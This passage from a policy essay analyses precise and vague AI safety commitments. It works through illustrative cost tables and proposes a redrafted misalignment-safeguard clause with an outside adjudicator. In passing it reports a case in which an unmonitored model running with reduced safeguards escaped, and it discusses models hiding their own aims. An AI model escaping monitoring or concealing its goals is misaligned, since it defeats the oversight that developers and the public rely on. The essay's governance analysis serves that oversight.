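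Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. He also reports that when Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, its next safety level, its risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressures". The old policy required a very demanding response once a model reached a threshold, and staff had to judge whether it had. If they couldn't weaken the response, the easiest way to avoid it was to conclude that the model hadn't reached the threshold. Anthropic later removed the response. It could also have given the judgement to someone who wouldn't be hurt by a pause.

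Gaming a precise test can leave measurable evidence, such as the gap between Volkswagen's emissions in the laboratory and on the road. It is harder to show that a company has read a vague word like "sufficient" in its own favour, because there is little to measure. Outsiders also have few chances to challenge such readings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow their safety frameworks are still limited, and there are no standardised audits.

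### When a fixed cut-off is worth its mistakes

With invented numbers, the costs of the two approaches can be compared. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous. A fixed cut-off stops 10 percent of safe models and misses 20 percent of dangerous ones. A company that judges for itself stops only 2 percent of safe models but misses half of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 950 are safe and 50 are dangerous:

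| | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 95 | 10 |
| Company's own judgement | 19 | 25 |

The cut-off causes 76 more needless halts than the company's judgement but 15 fewer misses. It is better if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a needless halt (76 ÷ 15). If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off's mistakes are as bad as 195 needless halts and the company's are as bad as 269. If a miss is only twice as bad, the company's judgement is better, with mistakes as bad as 69 needless halts against the cut-off's 115.

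The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *a* the extra share of safe models that the cut-off stops, and *b* the extra share of dangerous models that it catches. The break-even point is *a*(1 − *p*) ÷ *bp*, which here is (0.08 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05), or about 5.1. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, the break-even point rises to about 53. This helps explain why someone who thinks current models are almost certainly safe would find a strict cut-off wasteful, even if they agreed about how well it worked.

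Gaming makes the cut-off miss more dangerous models. If it still stops 95 safe ones, the break-even point changes as follows:

| Share of dangerous models the cut-off misses | Number missed out of 50 | How many needless halts a miss must cost for the cut-off to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | More than 5.1 |
| 30% | 15 | More than 7.6 |
| 40% | 20 | More than 15.2 |
| 45% | 22.5 | More than 30.4 |
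| 50% | 25 | The cut-off is never better |

The cut-off is still useful with a little gaming, but the break-even point rises quickly as the cut-off's miss rate approaches that of the company's own judgement. At a miss rate of 50 percent, the cut-off misses as many dangerous models as the company's judgement does and still stops more safe ones.

A fair comparison must also allow for companies judging dishonestly when there is no cut-off. If commercial pressure raises the miss rate of a company's own judgement from 50 to 70 percent, the company misses 35 dangerous models. If gaming raises the cut-off's miss rate to 40 percent, the cut-off misses 20. It therefore again prevents 15 misses, and the break-even point returns to about five.

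The cost of a miss depends on what the missed model does. Suppose one missed model in 100 leads to a disaster costing $200 billion, and a needless halt costs $100 million. A miss then costs $2 billion on average, as much as 20 halts. The cut-off is worth having even if it misses 40 percent of dangerous models, but not if it misses 45 percent. If the company would pay only a tenth of the cost of a disaster, a miss would cost it only as much as two halts, and it would prefer its own judgement to the cut-off even if nobody gamed the cut-off.

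A second test can restore much of the accuracy lost to gaming, as the road tests did with Volkswagen. Suppose gaming has raised the cut-off's miss rate to 40 percent, and an outside tester then examines every model that passes. If the tester catches half of the remaining dangerous models and wrongly stops 2 percent of the remaining safe ones, the combined miss rate falls back to 20 percent. The two tests together stop about 112 safe models instead of 95, and the break-even point falls from 15.2 to about 6.2. But a company that knows exactly what the second test contains can game it too.

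## How to write a commitment whose breach can be recognised

A commitment can combine fixed tests with an outsider's judgement, and the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a good candidate for this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, but it doesn't define that phrase or name an outside judge. The wording puzzled at least one reader long before the dispute. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the requirement and added "probably". A company could catch such problems before publication by giving several outsiders the clause and some invented facts, then asking each whether the company had complied.

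A redraft might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Redrafted wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every language model the company trains, including coding models and models it does not plan to release |
| Trigger | The model reaches the published cut-off on at least two of three named cybersecurity tests, or the company treats it as High for any other reason |
| Doubt | A test counts as passed if the model has not taken it, or if the company considers the result unreliable |
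| Deadline | Safeguards must work before more than 100 people can use the model, or before its copies together run with tools for more than 1,000 hours in a week, counting training and testing |
| Record | At least 14 days before the model passes either limit, the company gives the adjudicator a dated report listing each safeguard, how staff tested it, the result it needed and the result it got |
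| Adequacy | An outside adjudicator, whom the framework names, decides whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and publishes reasons. If they do not, the company must bring use back below both limits within 24 hours |
| Presumption | If the report is missing or late, the adjudicator presumes a breach. The company has 30 days to rebut this by publishing reasons why the model could not have caused severe harm by acting on its own, using only evidence it had at the deadline |
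| Unlisted danger | The company tells the adjudicator within three days if it finds evidence of a severe risk that the tests do not cover. The adjudicator may then apply the clause to the model |
| Amendment | A change that loosens the duty takes effect 60 days after publication, and never for a model that has already taken one of the tests |
| Deviations | The company publishes any departure from the clause within five working days, with its reasons |

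### Reasons for the wording

At OpenAI, passing the cyber cut-offs doesn't by itself create a duty, but in the redraft it is enough to require a report, whether or not the model is really High.

Requiring two passes out of three is a compromise. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models and catches 80 percent of dangerous ones, and the tests err independently.

| Passes needed | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models caught |
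|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| Two | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| Three | 0.1% | 51.2% |

Real cyber tests would often produce the same errors, so combining them would help less than this. The company would publish the cut-offs, the number of attempts and the scaffolding, but not the questions, because a model could memorise them.

Under the rule on doubt, a company gains nothing by testing late or badly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious internal alarms works similarly. The redraft would also cover untested small research models, but the company could easily clear them by running the tests.

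The deadline depends on internal use because a misaligned model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI has already adopted something like this for one model. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra faced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before broader internal deployment. The redraft explicitly includes training and testing because companies may not think of them as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), for example, treats research and internal deployment as separate stages, with sandboxes for the first and alignment tests for the second.

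The redraft leaves open whether the safeguards are adequate because the arguments for them vary so much. OpenAI's framework lists five claims a company might make about a possibly misaligned model: it can't act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or it has no means of causing harm. An investigator could check much of the last claim by examining the model's permissions. The claim that a model applies human values "in novel settings" is much harder to check, and a fixed score would probably give false confidence.

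Naming the adjudicator in advance stops the company from looking for a sympathetic one after a dispute begins. Governments could help by vetting candidates. Lehane endorsed SB 813, a California bill to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. In September 2026, the bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that stands unless the party it counts against disproves it. Here, it prevents a company from benefiting by keeping quiet, but still lets the company show that a missing report did not matter. Without the limit on evidence, a company could skip every report and look for a justification only when somebody complained.

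The company can't loosen the clause for a model that has taken one of the tests, because the company may by then know which wording the model would fail. It could still postpone the first test until a weaker clause took effect. But an untested model counts as having passed, so the old duty would apply during the 60 days of notice. Freezing the wording when training begins would close this loophole, but it would also bind the company to an outdated text for longer.

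The log of deviations addresses a problem seen in science, where researchers often departed from public plans without saying so. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of concerning model behaviour, covers how the company investigates and discloses such cases. With a deviation log, the company would be equally open about its own conduct.

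### The redraft in four cases

GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests, so it would have met the trigger. OpenAI's records would show whether more than 100 people could use the model internally. If they could, and OpenAI had filed no report, the adjudicator would have presumed a breach. Nobody would have had to argue whether a phrase in the risk column was also a condition in the safeguards column.

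OpenAI could have offered the proxy tests and expert opinions it already had, which it said showed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, to rebut the presumption. The adjudicator would have had to weigh this evidence against the model's strong TerminalBench score and its persistence in the US government's tests, and might have agreed with OpenAI. So the redraft settles whether OpenAI owed a report and who had to prove what, but not whether the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous.

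OpenAI also had time to change the wording. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, it wrote that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". If it wanted the duty to depend on autonomy, it could have said so then, before testing the model that would benefit from the change.

The redraft still works fairly well when a benchmark is saturated. If every new model scores 100 percent on all three tests, each one meets the trigger, and the company has to write a report for it. The reports should take less work over time, since OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next. Saturation is more of a problem for the rebuttal, because a company can't use a test to show that its model lacks autonomy if every model gets full marks. The company would need a harder test before the deadline, and the adjudicator would have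 to judge whether that test was any good.

The Hugging Face breach is a useful example of a danger that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could fully test their cyber abilities. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company had underestimated the model that escaped and so had not been monitoring it. The redraft addresses that mistake by treating a model as having passed any test it hasn't taken. Testers may need to switch off a model's refusals, but they can still isolate and monitor it.

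Even so, the redraft could have missed the unreleased model. If few people had access to it, the duty would have applied only if the model ran for more than 1,000 hours a week in total. One copy running throughout a weekend uses only 48 hours, so OpenAI would have needed 21 copies to exceed the limit. The redraft also counts testing partly because the breach has already happened, and someone writing in 2025 might easily have left testing out.

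The provision on unlisted dangers would have applied only after OpenAI found evidence of the risk. The adjudicator could then have extended the clause to the unreleased model, which might have prevented a second breach but not the first. OpenAI itself went further and now requires monitoring whenever models "of Sol capability or higher" use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, with no minimum number of hours. A later version of the clause could copy this requirement, but someone would have to decide which models were at least as capable as Sol.

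Finally, suppose a rival releases a similar model without safeguards. Under the redraft, this doesn't excuse the company, because the only acceptable rebuttal is that its own model could not have caused severe harm by acting alone. The rival's release doesn't make the company's model less likely to sabotage the company. An exception for rivals makes more sense for safeguards against misuse, which achieve less if criminals can use the rival's model instead.

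The company could still change the clause. If the rival released its model on 1 March and the company published an amendment on 2 March, the weaker wording would take effect on 1 May, but only for models that had not yet been tested. Critics would have two months to object. Applying the redraft here takes little judgement, but the redraft can't stop a company from deciding that competition matters more than the promise.

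### Proposals that fix other parts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation. A commitment to produce a safety case mainly specifies what record must exist. It may deal with unforeseen dangers better than a list of tests, because the company has to argue that the whole system is safe. But someone still has to decide what "acceptably" means, and a separate rule has to set the deadline.

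The redrafted clause could use a safety case as its report, and the adjudicator would decide whether the argument was good enough. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training continues would give the report a due date. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

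Public goals like those in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap have a deadline and sometimes a test, but the company grades itself afterwards. Such goals suit research, where an ambitious goal can be worth setting even if the company misses it. They are less suitable for misalignment safeguards, because missing the goal could mean that a dangerous model is already running without those safeguards.

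OpenAI's latest proposal aims to get companies to use the same thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI would tie the first threshold to people's ability to monitor models.

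The proposal names a measure, perplexity, but not a threshold. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, but does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. Constantin notes that the post also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

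Even with a cut-off, companies would have to agree how to calculate the score. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and perplexity is usually the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Suppose two models each give the same 1,000-word passage a probability whose natural logarithm is −3,000. The first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of e^3, or about 20. The second splits it into 1,500 and has a perplexity of e^2, or about 7.4. The second model's lower perplexity makes it look far better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Companies could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need a passage that no model had seen in training.

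Shared thresholds would do more about careless rivals than the redraft would. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and a common rule would place the same burden on every company that followed it. But nobody could show that a company had broken the rule until somebody supplied the cut-off, the monitoring test and the adjudicator.

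### Objections to precise terms

Companies may refuse to sign anything this exact. Their lawyers would have good reason to object, since a precise framework is easier for California's attorney general to enforce. The redraft makes signing easier to accept by letting a company explain a missed deadline, and much of it resembles what some developers already do. Stelling and colleagues found that a framework combining the best existing practices would score far higher than any single company's, so some firmer terms are already in use.

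A law could require every developer to accept the same terms, which would remove the fear of falling behind rivals. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. But in the same post he promises that OpenAI will slow or stop when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is unacceptable. Without a law, nobody can make a company accept the terms, but critics can still ask which ones it rejects. A company would struggle to explain, for example, why it couldn't count how many people use a model.

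The other serious objection is that a commitment may be precise only about what is easy to measure. For example, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" in research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The length of the wait is precise, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and what the research is aimed at.

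The redraft has a similar weakness. It fixes hours, dates and numbers of users, but the hardest question is whether a model is hiding aims of its own. A team short of time might perfect its report and neglect the safeguards. To guard against this, the adjudicator can test the safeguards independently and reject even a complete report if they fail. The report should also list what the company could not measure, as OpenAI already asks staff to list "notable limitations" under its framework. If nobody has a reliable test for hidden aims, the adjudicator would still sometimes have to decide whether to allow large-scale use without knowing whether the model has them.
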